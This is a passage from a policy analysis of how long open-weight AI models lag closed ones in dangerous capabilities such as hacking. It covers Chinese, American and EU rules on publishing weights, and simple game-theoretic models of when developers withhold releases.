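Zuckerberg's critics made this complaint about Meta. Platformer observed that the policy proposals in his essay, such as legal protection for distillation, closely match Meta's interests. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that open models are important but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its models.

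Such suspicion is a good reason to demand evidence, but it can't settle whether a particular model is dangerous. In April, Schneier on Security complained that Anthropic had not published Mythos Preview's false-alarm rate, and reported that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the model's showcased findings with smaller public models. A month later, Anthropic reported that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the model's more serious findings in open-source software and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. The model's hacking ability was real, though Anthropic may well have welcomed the publicity.

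## Do governments push developers to publish or to withhold?

The Chinese and American governments have both encouraged developers to publish weights, and neither has publicly stopped an open release because the model was too dangerous. This has probably kept the lag shorter. That could change quickly. In October 2026 China began requiring companies to register certain technology, including some AI models, before releasing it openly or licensing it abroad, and it proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. If officials use these powers to stop releases, their orders will lengthen the lag.

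### What China gains from open models

Open models give China influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China created to help developing countries catch up in AI. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares the organization with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also set up. The bank has to arrange finance for each project, whereas anyone can already download a Chinese model. The paper also quotes Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor who expects countries that receive the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. He may be too optimistic, since a government that runs a Chinese model such as Qwen on its own machines can retrain it and ignore the rules.

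Open releases have raised China's technical standing too. DeepSeek's R1 showed in January 2025 that Chinese laboratories were closer to American ones than most people had thought, and outsiders could check this by running the model. By August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites.

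American controls on chip exports give China another reason to favour publishing. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, Cheung and Wang report. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion between them. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models on their own chips. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to the best Chinese models, which makes China less dependent on the American chip company Nvidia. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that systems built on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips could already run Kimi K3 when Moonshot published its weights.

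Cheung and Wang add that Chinese ministries, banks and the military can run an open model offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier who could cut them off. This is a weaker reason to publish, because a Chinese company could give its weights to a ministry privately.

Most of these benefits don't depend on publishing the most dangerous models. A country that wants a free model for its schools doesn't need one that can break into Firefox. Beijing could therefore stop a few releases and keep most of its influence abroad. Its technical reputation would suffer more, since the models that impress foreign programmers tend to be good at hacking as well. Stanford HAI thinks government support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, but sees no guarantee that this support will continue.

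### Xi Jinping's speech

China's president, Xi Jinping, urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026) when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Some observers took his remarks as a promise that China would keep publishing its models.

Xi then called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency plans to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". He later asked for constant improvement of measures against loss of control. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", probably a criticism of American export controls.

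Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's speech left the tension between openness and control unresolved. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 government plan, which predates today's language models. China's rules on generative AI also call for the state to give equal emphasis to development and security. Xi did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before security came first, so an official could cite the speech to approve a risky release or to block it.

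### Why has Beijing not stopped a release?

Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so he infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

Webster doubts the common speculation that the Communist Party will close the models down once they help dissidents. Reaching many people in China means using platforms that check identities and monitor what users write, so the authorities could probably trace a campaign whether or not AI helped to write it. A dissident running the largest models privately might also need hardware worth millions of dollars.

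He considers hacking a more plausible trigger. Chinese officials would not want criminals or hostile states to attack Chinese systems with a Chinese model, and a disaster abroad could damage China's reputation as Covid did. But those systems were already vulnerable, and the United States has stronger models. An open release would make a real difference only if some group wanted to attack China and had the skill and computing power to do so, but lacked a good enough model.

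An engineer at Z.ai similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to use the largest models on a threatening scale. But attackers can rent computing power, and in the British tests, one full attempt at a long network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46.

The risk of biological or chemical weapons could also change Chinese officials' minds, especially if someone demonstrated that a model could help make them. Even then, Webster expects that officials might require developers to filter training data or improve refusals rather than forbid publication. Refusals alone would achieve little once the weights were public.

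Finally, Chinese officials may think they have time. Webster puts the best Chinese models roughly six months behind the American ones, so Americans should run into any new danger first, and Beijing could then block releases still in preparation. But the warning time shrinks as Chinese models catch up, and a danger may appear only after someone removes a model's safeguards, which is much harder to do to a closed American model than to a downloaded one.

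Z.ai's release of the GLM-5.3 weights, 11 days after Webster's article appeared, was a test of this account. The model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Beijing let the release go ahead. Seven weeks later, the commerce ministry proposed its controls on AI hacking technology. Either officials considered GLM-5.3's level of danger acceptable, or they did not yet have a rule to block it. The second explanation seems more likely, because the ministry had been consulting companies about such rules since at least early July.

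### The analysts who expect tighter rules

Reuters reported on 7 July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. The options went as far as barring public release, according to an analysis by the American think tank CNAS (2026).

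Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) attributes the talks to Beijing's desire to copy the US government, which was working with companies to control who could use models like Mythos. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the *South China Morning Post* that China might decide, as the United States had, that such models were too dangerous to release, especially openly.

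Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system. At a meeting convened by a court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers of basic models should only have to file paperwork. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally keep core technology closed if it affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to the public.

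Chen's top tier could apply to a model because it is valuable to China rather than because it is dangerous. A government can withhold technology to protect an advantage, as a company can to protect revenue. The lag would grow in both cases, but it might grow most in fields that matter to the military or industry and hardly at all in biology.

CNAS points out that officials have no reliable way to measure dangerous abilities. If they set the limit for release in the wrong place, a dangerous model can pass and spread around the world.

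### What can Chinese officials already stop?

The Chinese government already had strong powers over its AI developers before October. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes regulations from 2022 and 2023 that give the authorities access to models' training data and parameters. Developers must also register AI products for the public and pass a security assessment before deploying them. These rules mostly concern political content and state control, and they don't set a level of hacking or biological skill at which a company must keep its weights private. But a company that needs official approval for its chatbot has good reason to listen if an official asks it not to publish something.

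China's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) is the order closest to a filing rule for weights. The Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry issued it on 16 October, proposing to add 40 technologies to the list of those whose export China prohibits or restricts. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models and agents. Public comments closed on 15 November, but a registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the new list comes into force. Before a company exports any of these technologies, for instance by selling them to a foreign buyer or licensing them for use abroad, it must register the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value.

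That form suits a contract with one foreign customer better than an upload that anyone can download, but MiniMax and DeepSeek have both used it for open releases. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the Commerce Ministry's technology export registration, which it needed to open-source and license several recent and forthcoming models, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

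The proposed controls would treat a model quite differently depending on how it is supplied abroad. The table is based on the ministry's explanation, as reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026).

| What the company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Uses technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
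| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence or similar relief |
| Runs a restricted model on its own servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Deploys a restricted model on other servers abroad | Needs an export licence |
| Exports prohibited technology | Forbidden |

China's commerce ministry says a company could release a model as open source almost as soon as it files to do so. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson lists support for open source among the aims of revising the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. At least on paper, publishing a model to the whole world would be easier than licensing it privately to one foreign company.

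The first registrations suggest that officials were not examining models closely. State media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had finished registering six days after the order, and MiniMax's registration covered models it had not yet released. An account linked to CCTV said that companies could continue selling their AI "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The procedure may even encourage some releases. A start-up founder told Cailian Press (2026, *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*) that small companies had previously had to guess what was allowed, and had held back abroad for fear of breaking a rule.

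Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) puts more weight on what Beijing could do later. She writes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so. Once companies file for every important release, officials can delay one by not approving it.

Two entries in the proposal determine how much it would affect dangerous models. China would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. If the entries cover only purpose-built tools, they will hardly affect Kimi or GLM. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the ministry's concern as systems "capable of autonomously generating and modifying malicious software", and a strong general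 model can do that. If the entries cover such models too, Z.ai might be unable to publish a successor to GLM-5.3. This broader reading is less likely because the ministry has said that the controls will be narrow and that most entries have specific technical limits.

Because the controls exempt public technology, each open release could put more hacking ability outside them. Similarly, DeepSeek's checks become looser when a rival releases a model.

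If Beijing did make licences hard to get, companies could still sell access to the same models abroad through an API. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that officials care about whether the underlying technology leaves China, not whether foreigners use it. Relying on API sales would suit Alibaba, which has plenty of servers, but would be harder for Z.ai, whose product director has said that American customers don't accept its API.

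The order has not visibly lengthened the lag so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the order, and Alibaba published a small Qwen4 model in December. China's support for open models still shortens the lag on balance, though China might soon lengthen it for hacking.

It is harder to say whether Chinese developers' recent caution reflects their own judgement. A week after the proposal, Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, and DeepSeek published its risk policy less than seven weeks after the proposal. Moonshot must have started removing the material earlier, since it did so as part of training, but Chinese companies had known since July that controls might come. A developer that withholds a model because it expects officials to object still lengthens the lag, but its restraint will last only as long as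 the officials care. Restraint over a risk that the ministry has said little about, such as manipulation, would be better evidence of a developer's own judgement.

### American support for open weights

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. It left the decision to publish with developers but told federal agencies to support open models, for example by helping start-ups and academics get computing power and helping small businesses adopt the models. The administration wanted American open models to become the standard that the rest of the world builds on. The plan also called for evaluating Chinese models for national security risks, but according to Remler, the Department of Commerce had published only three evaluations by June 2026, all late.

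The US government also has little power over weights that are already public. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The new administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the United States has no legal tool for controlling weights.

The US government has used export controls to restrict access to closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the move to the models' hacking ability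 and says the government had lifted the controls by early July.

A similar letter might stop an American developer such as Meta from publishing a model's weights if it arrived before release, though nobody has tested this in court. Such controls don't slow open-weight developers when they are applied to closed models. They can even reduce the time foreign defenders have to prepare, by cutting off their access to the closed model while open models catch up.

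### The July letter and calls for a ban

Kimi K3 started an argument in Washington about banning Chinese open models. Cheung and Wang report that some people wanted to ban models by country of origin or make companies label them. The legal publication Lawfare describes a push to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table". According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and said distillation was common in both countries.

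Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter in July opposing broad restrictions on open models. Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026) reports that Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, led the effort and that OpenAI and Google also signed. Many signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to companies that host open models, and Microsoft hosts such models itself. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, and opposing restrictions does not commit them to publishing those models.

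Anthropic refused to sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with most of it but believed the opposite of two of its claims: that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and that spreading AI widely gives defenders an advantage over attackers. The slow patching of the flaws that Mythos Preview found gives some support to his view on hacking.

A ban on Chinese models would probably do little to lengthen the lag for criminals. It would stop law-abiding American companies from hosting or using the models, but the files would remain on servers elsewhere and on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them. It would also take the models away from defenders such as Hugging Face.

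A ban could still discourage publication indirectly, because Chinese companies would have less reason to publish weights if they lost the American market. Beijing's interest in developing countries would remain, however. An article in Just Security argues that restrictions are unlikely to keep the United States ahead in AI, because export controls may delay competitors but cannot determine who leads once developers around the world are adapting open models.

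### Would new American rules reach open releases?

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute proposal, would push American companies to publish more. The leading laboratories want legal protection from antitrust law (a safe harbour) so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a laboratory would get this protection only if it committed to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passed an independent risk evaluation.

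This would shorten the lag for most abilities, because American companies now publish weights irregularly and rarely open even their older models. For dangerous abilities, the effect would depend on the evaluation. A strict evaluator could block a model that its developer would otherwise have published, while a weak one would let it be released on schedule. Regular releases would also make the reason for a missing model clearer, because if a company skipped a promised release after a failed evaluation, outsiders would know that it had withheld the model for safety.

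The White House accord of September 2026 has less influence on publication. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary. An auditor could make Meta more careful before its next open release, but the accord does not forbid such releases, and none of the six companies is Chinese.

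A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would go further. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the bill, the government could block a model if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. With an open-weight model, officials would have to win that case before the release, and they might not know enough about the model by then, because some developers announce the weights only days in advance.

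American policy has so far shortened the lag slightly by encouraging open models and leaving developers to decide whether to release them. American developers therefore make that decision more independently than Chinese ones do. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April and opened a later version in October. The government supported open weights at the time, but no known order required either decision.

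### What did the United States and China agree?

Presidents Trump and Xi met in the United States in late September, and Hall expected Chinese open models to complicate their discussion of AI safety. AsiaOne reports that the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI that month and a channel for communicating about incidents. They had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. AsiaOne mentions no agreement on open weights.

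If criminals used a Chinese model to attack American companies, the US government could use the incident channel to share the evidence with Chinese officials before accusing China publicly. That might lead those officials to stop the next release, but it would not affect the lag for the model used in the attacks.

If the United States and China promised not to publish models above some level of danger, the promise would be easier to check than most agreements on AI, because everyone can see a published model. Agreeing on the level would be much harder. The United States has the best closed models and would lose little by accepting a low limit, while China would lose part of its response to American chip controls.

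### Where the EU's exemption ends

The EU's AI Act gives developers a small incentive to publish weights. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, developers of free and open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on their models. Open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

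To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that doesn't ban commercial use or set limits based on the number of users. Meta's Muse Glimmer should meet the licence condition because its licence is permissive. Muse Spark Open and Qwen3.8-Max probably don't, because their licences set revenue limits.

The exemption does not apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk. Whatever their licence, developers of these models must provide all the documentation, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach that threshold after about 17.5 trillion tokens, around half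 of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Today's largest open-weight models are therefore likely to be above the threshold.

The limit is based on computing power rather than danger, so a small model with excellent hacking skills could fall below it. A developer whose model exceeds the limit can still publish the weights if it meets the other duties. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with open-weight models.

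The EU's rules probably lengthen the lag by a few weeks at most, when a developer delays a release to finish its tests and paperwork. If a developer withheld a model because of those tests, the decision would be partly its own, because the Act requires it to look for danger but doesn't define how much is too much. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares policies in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standards for releasing open-weight models. A developer that delays its European release while publishing the weights elsewhere gives defenders in Europe no extra time, because attackers can download the files from any country.

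## How much does one developer's restraint lengthen the lag?

If a developer withholds a model, the lag grows only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. In late 2026 that often took only weeks. The lag grows much more when several developers withhold, but any one of them can end it by publishing.

### A simple model

Suppose developer i reaches a capability on date aᵢ and waits a time dᵢ before publishing the weights. If it withholds the model for good, dᵢ is infinite. If the first closed model showed the capability on date c, the lag is

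L = min(aᵢ + dᵢ) − c,

where min(aᵢ + dᵢ) is the earliest date on which anyone publishes.

Suppose a closed model shows the capability in month 0, and open-weight developers A, B and C reach it in months 5, 7 and 12. Each publishes its model's weights immediately unless it decides to withhold them.

| Who withholds | Who publishes first | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | 5 months |
| Only B | A | 5 months |
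| Only A | B | 7 months |
| A and B | C | 12 months |
| A, B and C | Nobody | No end |

If A withholds its weights, the lag grows by only two months, however long A keeps them private, because B publishes in month 7. A two-week delay by A adds two weeks, but a six-month delay still adds only two months. Withholding by B adds nothing if A publishes, but five months if A also withholds.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was in B's position on hacking. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which people could already download, solved slightly more of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, so withholding K3.1 Pro would not have lengthened the lag on that test.

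Nobody knows in advance when each developer will publish. Commey gives each route to a capability a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time and adds the chances together. On that assumption, if five developers would each take 20 months on average to publish, the first will publish after four months on average. If one withholds, the average rises to five months. If three withhold, it rises to ten. The calculation also assumes that the developers progress independently. In practice, a new training method can help several of them at once, which brings their dates closer together, so one developer's restraint adds less delay.

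Extra months help only if defenders use them. In Commey's model, selected defenders get the closed model immediately but need time to deploy protection. The chance that they finish before the public release, and before attackers find another source, is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the time until the public release. With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95 a year, P is 55% for a lag of five months, 63% for seven and 70% for twelve. Even an endless lag would raise it only to 72%, because attackers might steal the model or distil it. These figures are probably a little low, since Commey's rate for attackers already includes rivals' releases.

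*The Oracle's Gambit* makes two extra months look more valuable. In its simulation of the release of Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders was about five and a half months (168 days). A's restraint would turn a head start that is slightly too short into one that is long enough. But that figure is for a case with two software flaws, and the best head start was about half as long with only one. The simulation also relied on a panel of AI models to estimate how fast each side works.

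### Who would publish instead?

By the end of 2026, more developers could train a strong open-weight model, so the gap between A and B was probably shrinking. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, saying customers wanted to run and customise models themselves. It compared Ergo with other open-weight models on an internal software engineering test and the public coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0.

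| Developer and model | Amazon's test | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Relevant promise or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Ergo | 65.4 | 46.2 | Adequate safeguards for any model above its risk thresholds |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.6 | 63.3 | Aims not to extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling 2 Small | 51.3 | 12.9 | Fine-tuned the first Inkling to find its worst uses |
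| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | 44.3 | 36.9 | Has recommended suspending models that cross a red line |
| Mistral, Large 4 | 39.4 | 30.1 | Three weeks of outside testing before publication |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | 28.1 | 5.1 | Safeguards must reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.1 | 0.0 | Outside audits under the White House accord |

Amazon did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba in this comparison, though both can also publish strong models. Nvidia's model was far behind on these tests, but Nvidia makes the chips most of the others use and could probably catch up if it chose to.

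In February 2025, Amazon published a safety framework covering weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research, and promised not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. For an open-weight model, that should mean safeguards that still work after someone retrains it. Amazon, Meta, Z.ai and the French company Mistral had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. Signatories agreed not to deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds.

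Mistral launched Large 4 as a preview on 6 October and planned to publish the weights on 27 October, after testing by developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Mistral kept training the model during those three weeks, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral advertised the published model as "Trusted by Defenders". As with GLM-5.3, training for defence may also have made the published version more useful to attackers than the preview.

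Nvidia's promises under the White House accord do not specify a level of danger at which it must keep weights private. Amazon and Mistral did not sign the accord.

The Terminal-Bench scores give a rough idea of how soon another developer would release a similarly capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April, scored 13.1, and four of the open-weight models scored higher. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August, Mistral published Large 4 in late October, and Moonshot and Amazon published theirs in early November and on 1 December. Judging by these models alone, the lag behind GPT-5.5 would have grown by two months if Z.ai had withheld its model, and by only another week if Mistral had done the same. If Moonshot had also withheld its model, the lag would have grown by about three months in total.

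The true gain might have been smaller, because Amazon did not report scores for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which both came out before GLM-5.3. Coding scores are also only a rough guide to a model's hacking ability and almost no guide to its ability in biology. If few developers train their models on biological data, one developer's restraint could matter much more in biology.

### Costs, chips and distillation

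The lag also changes for reasons other than withholding, such as the cost of training. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to Franzen. That is about 5.8 million processor-hours, or $23 million at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Many companies and governments could afford that. Training a model to match the best closed ones costs more, and if the cost rises faster than budgets, some developers will drop out and the lag will grow.

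Limits on chips can delay Chinese developers in particular. Commey notes that in January 2026 the US government began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to approved Chinese buyers case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse. In May, however, it kept its worldwide licence requirement for companies with headquarters in China. Such controls can slow the training of the next model, but they can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Their effect on the lag also depends on which developer comes next. If a shortage delayed A from month 5 to month 10, and B were an American or European company with plenty of chips, the lag would grow only to seven months.

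Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, shortens the lag because it usually takes much less compute than learning to solve the same tasks by trial and error. It helps less with abilities that the stronger model's service blocks, such as writing exploits.

A developer that keeps its weights private but sells access may gain less time than the simple model predicts, because competitors can use distillation. If B can train on the outputs of A's service, it might reach the capability in month 6 instead of month 7. But keeping the weights private also slows B down, because B can't retrain them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) includes this effect in its model of competition, in which a more open developer attracts more use but also helps later entrants. If B had planned to build on A's weights, this delay could be much longer than the time B saves through distillation.

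### When closed developers slow down

In November 2026 the leading closed developers began to slow down. 刘 reports that OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation from November to January to allow more time for work on safeguards. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Both companies also faced growing internal disputes over whether some models were too powerful to release.

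A pause by the closed developer can shorten the lag. In the worked example, a two-month pause would delay the closed developer's reaching the capability until month 2. If A still publishes in month 5, the lag falls from five months to three. Attackers can download the capability on the same day, but defenders lose two months of preparation. If the pause lasted more than five months, A would reach the capability first and defenders would have no head start.

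This assumes that A doesn't need the closed model. If A had planned to distil it, A would have to wait too. If that wait were also two months, the lag would stay at five months, but everyone would get the capability later. That could still be useful, because work such as improving the screening of DNA orders doesn't require the new model.

A company that keeps a finished model internal instead of pausing can continue its research while competitors have nothing to distil. But *The Oracle's Gambit* shows that this may not help defenders, because a model that nobody outside the company can use leaves defenders and attackers with the same older tools. Defenders gain an advantage only if the company lets them use the new model before attackers can.

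*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. It describes a stable arrangement in which a leader that gets too far ahead of safety pauses until either safety or its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing. Once the two firms are level and at the limit of what is safe, both advance only as fast as safety does. The pause therefore removes the leader's lead, and the arrangement works only if the other firm also slows down once it has caught up. For an open-weight developer, slowing down then would mean giving up the chance to take the lead.

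Slowing down could have a much larger effect if AI research itself speeds up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human experts in every field in 18 months, with half of the progress in the last three. A developer five months behind would be about a third of the way along when the leader finished, so the same lag as today would mean a very large gap in ability. Forecasts are too uncertain to plan around this scenario. The published forecasts Gan cites for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months, but with a one-in-ten chance of it taking longer than 3.6 years in the fastest forecast and 15.5 years in the slowest.

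### When does restraint spread?

A developer that cares about misuse has more reason to withhold a model if it expects the next developer to withhold too, because its restraint will then prevent harm for longer. Restraint can therefore spread or collapse as developers' expectations of each other change.

Suppose developers A, B and C would each gain 10 units of profit by publishing. Each month that anyone can download the capability is as bad for A and B as losing 3 units of profit each, whoever published it, because they care about the victims or because attacks damage the whole industry. C doesn't care and will publish in month 12.

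If A expects B to publish in month 7, withholding prevents only two months of harm. That is worth 6 units to A, less than the 10 it would give up, so A publishes. If A expects B to withhold, its restraint prevents seven months of harm, worth 21 units, so A withholds. B then weighs its 10 units of profit against five months of harm, worth 15 units, so it withholds too and the lag is 12 months.

Now suppose B values preventing the harm at only 1 unit a month. B will publish in month 7, because the five months of harm it could prevent are worth only 5 units to it. A can foresee this, so it publishes in month 5. The lag drops from 12 months to 5, even though A cares about the harm as much as before and B could not have published until month 7.

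This example gives some support to the hypothesis that developers will become more cautious as hazards grow. If A lost 6 units a month from the harm, it would withhold even if it expected B to publish, because it would lose 12 units over two months of harm. Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk, they may race or restrain themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high, mutual restraint is stable and racing is not. Faster progress in safety and more patience about profits also favour restraint.

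However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If criminals use an open-weight model to rob hospitals, its developer will probably stay in business, and the victims will bear most of the losses. The hazard to the public could therefore grow a great deal before it changed the developer's decision. Making developers liable for harm done with their own weights would also give A a reason to withhold even if B was about to publish, because A would pay only for the misuse of its own model.

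Developers that withhold models for commercial reasons tend to stop doing so when they fall behind. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* predicts that a developer that is sure to lose its market to a newcomer will be as open as possible, because it has no future position to protect. This is a problem in the lag model because the next-best developers decide how long the leader's restraint lasts.

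Gan estimates how much one laboratory's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe in the race to build more capable models. In Gan's scenario, three laboratories each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory almost stops this research, its rivals cut their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%, so one laboratory's restraint achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would. Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not last, since each laboratory could gain by breaking it.

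The figures are illustrative, and Gan models the speed of research rather than the release of weights. One open-weight developer could easily achieve less than 27% by withholding its weights. In Gan's model, each laboratory's research adds its own danger, so stopping one laboratory removes some of the danger for good. But a second downloadable model with the same hacking skills as the first adds much less danger than the first did.

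Competition also becomes harder to restrain as more companies join. In one version of Gan's calculation, two laboratories would each use 11% of their computing power for this research, three would each use 50%, and four would each use 95%, the most the calculation allows. Open-weight developers face a similar problem, because each additional developer makes it more likely that someone will publish soon after another withholds.

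Gan does find one way openness could slow the race. If every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead by working faster, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. But real releases come with delays, companies keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. The result also concerns accidents in developing powerful AI, so it doesn't show that publishing weights would reduce misuse by criminals.

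### Could developers agree on a threshold?

If A and B shared a threshold, each would know that the other was going to withhold, so neither would have to give up revenue for only a few weeks of extra lag. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that developers keep publishing models in the two lower tiers, so that people can still study and adapt them, but withhold the weights of the most capable ones. *Beyond the Binary* also recommends tiers, with release decisions based on concrete, testable safety criteria.

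The threshold would have to be absolute, meaning that it describes what a model can do rather than how it compares with models already available. Under a relative threshold like DeepSeek's, one company's release would loosen the rule for everyone else. But under an absolute threshold, if an outsider published an equally dangerous model, members would have to keep withholding theirs and losing customers while preventing little harm. They might reasonably insist on an exception for that case, which would bring back part of the relative rule.

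Nearly every developer that could reach the threshold soon would have to join the agreement, including companies in the United States, China and France. As with commercial closures, staying out would become more profitable as others joined. But in the worked example, an agreement between A and B alone would still add seven months to the lag, so a partial agreement can be worthwhile if the remaining developers are far behind.

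A member could break the agreement quickly by releasing a forbidden model, and the others could punish it only by changing what they did with later models. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Members would therefore want to test each other's models before release. They would also have to agree on how much retraining to include in the tests, since outsiders might retrain a model that was just below the threshold and push it over.

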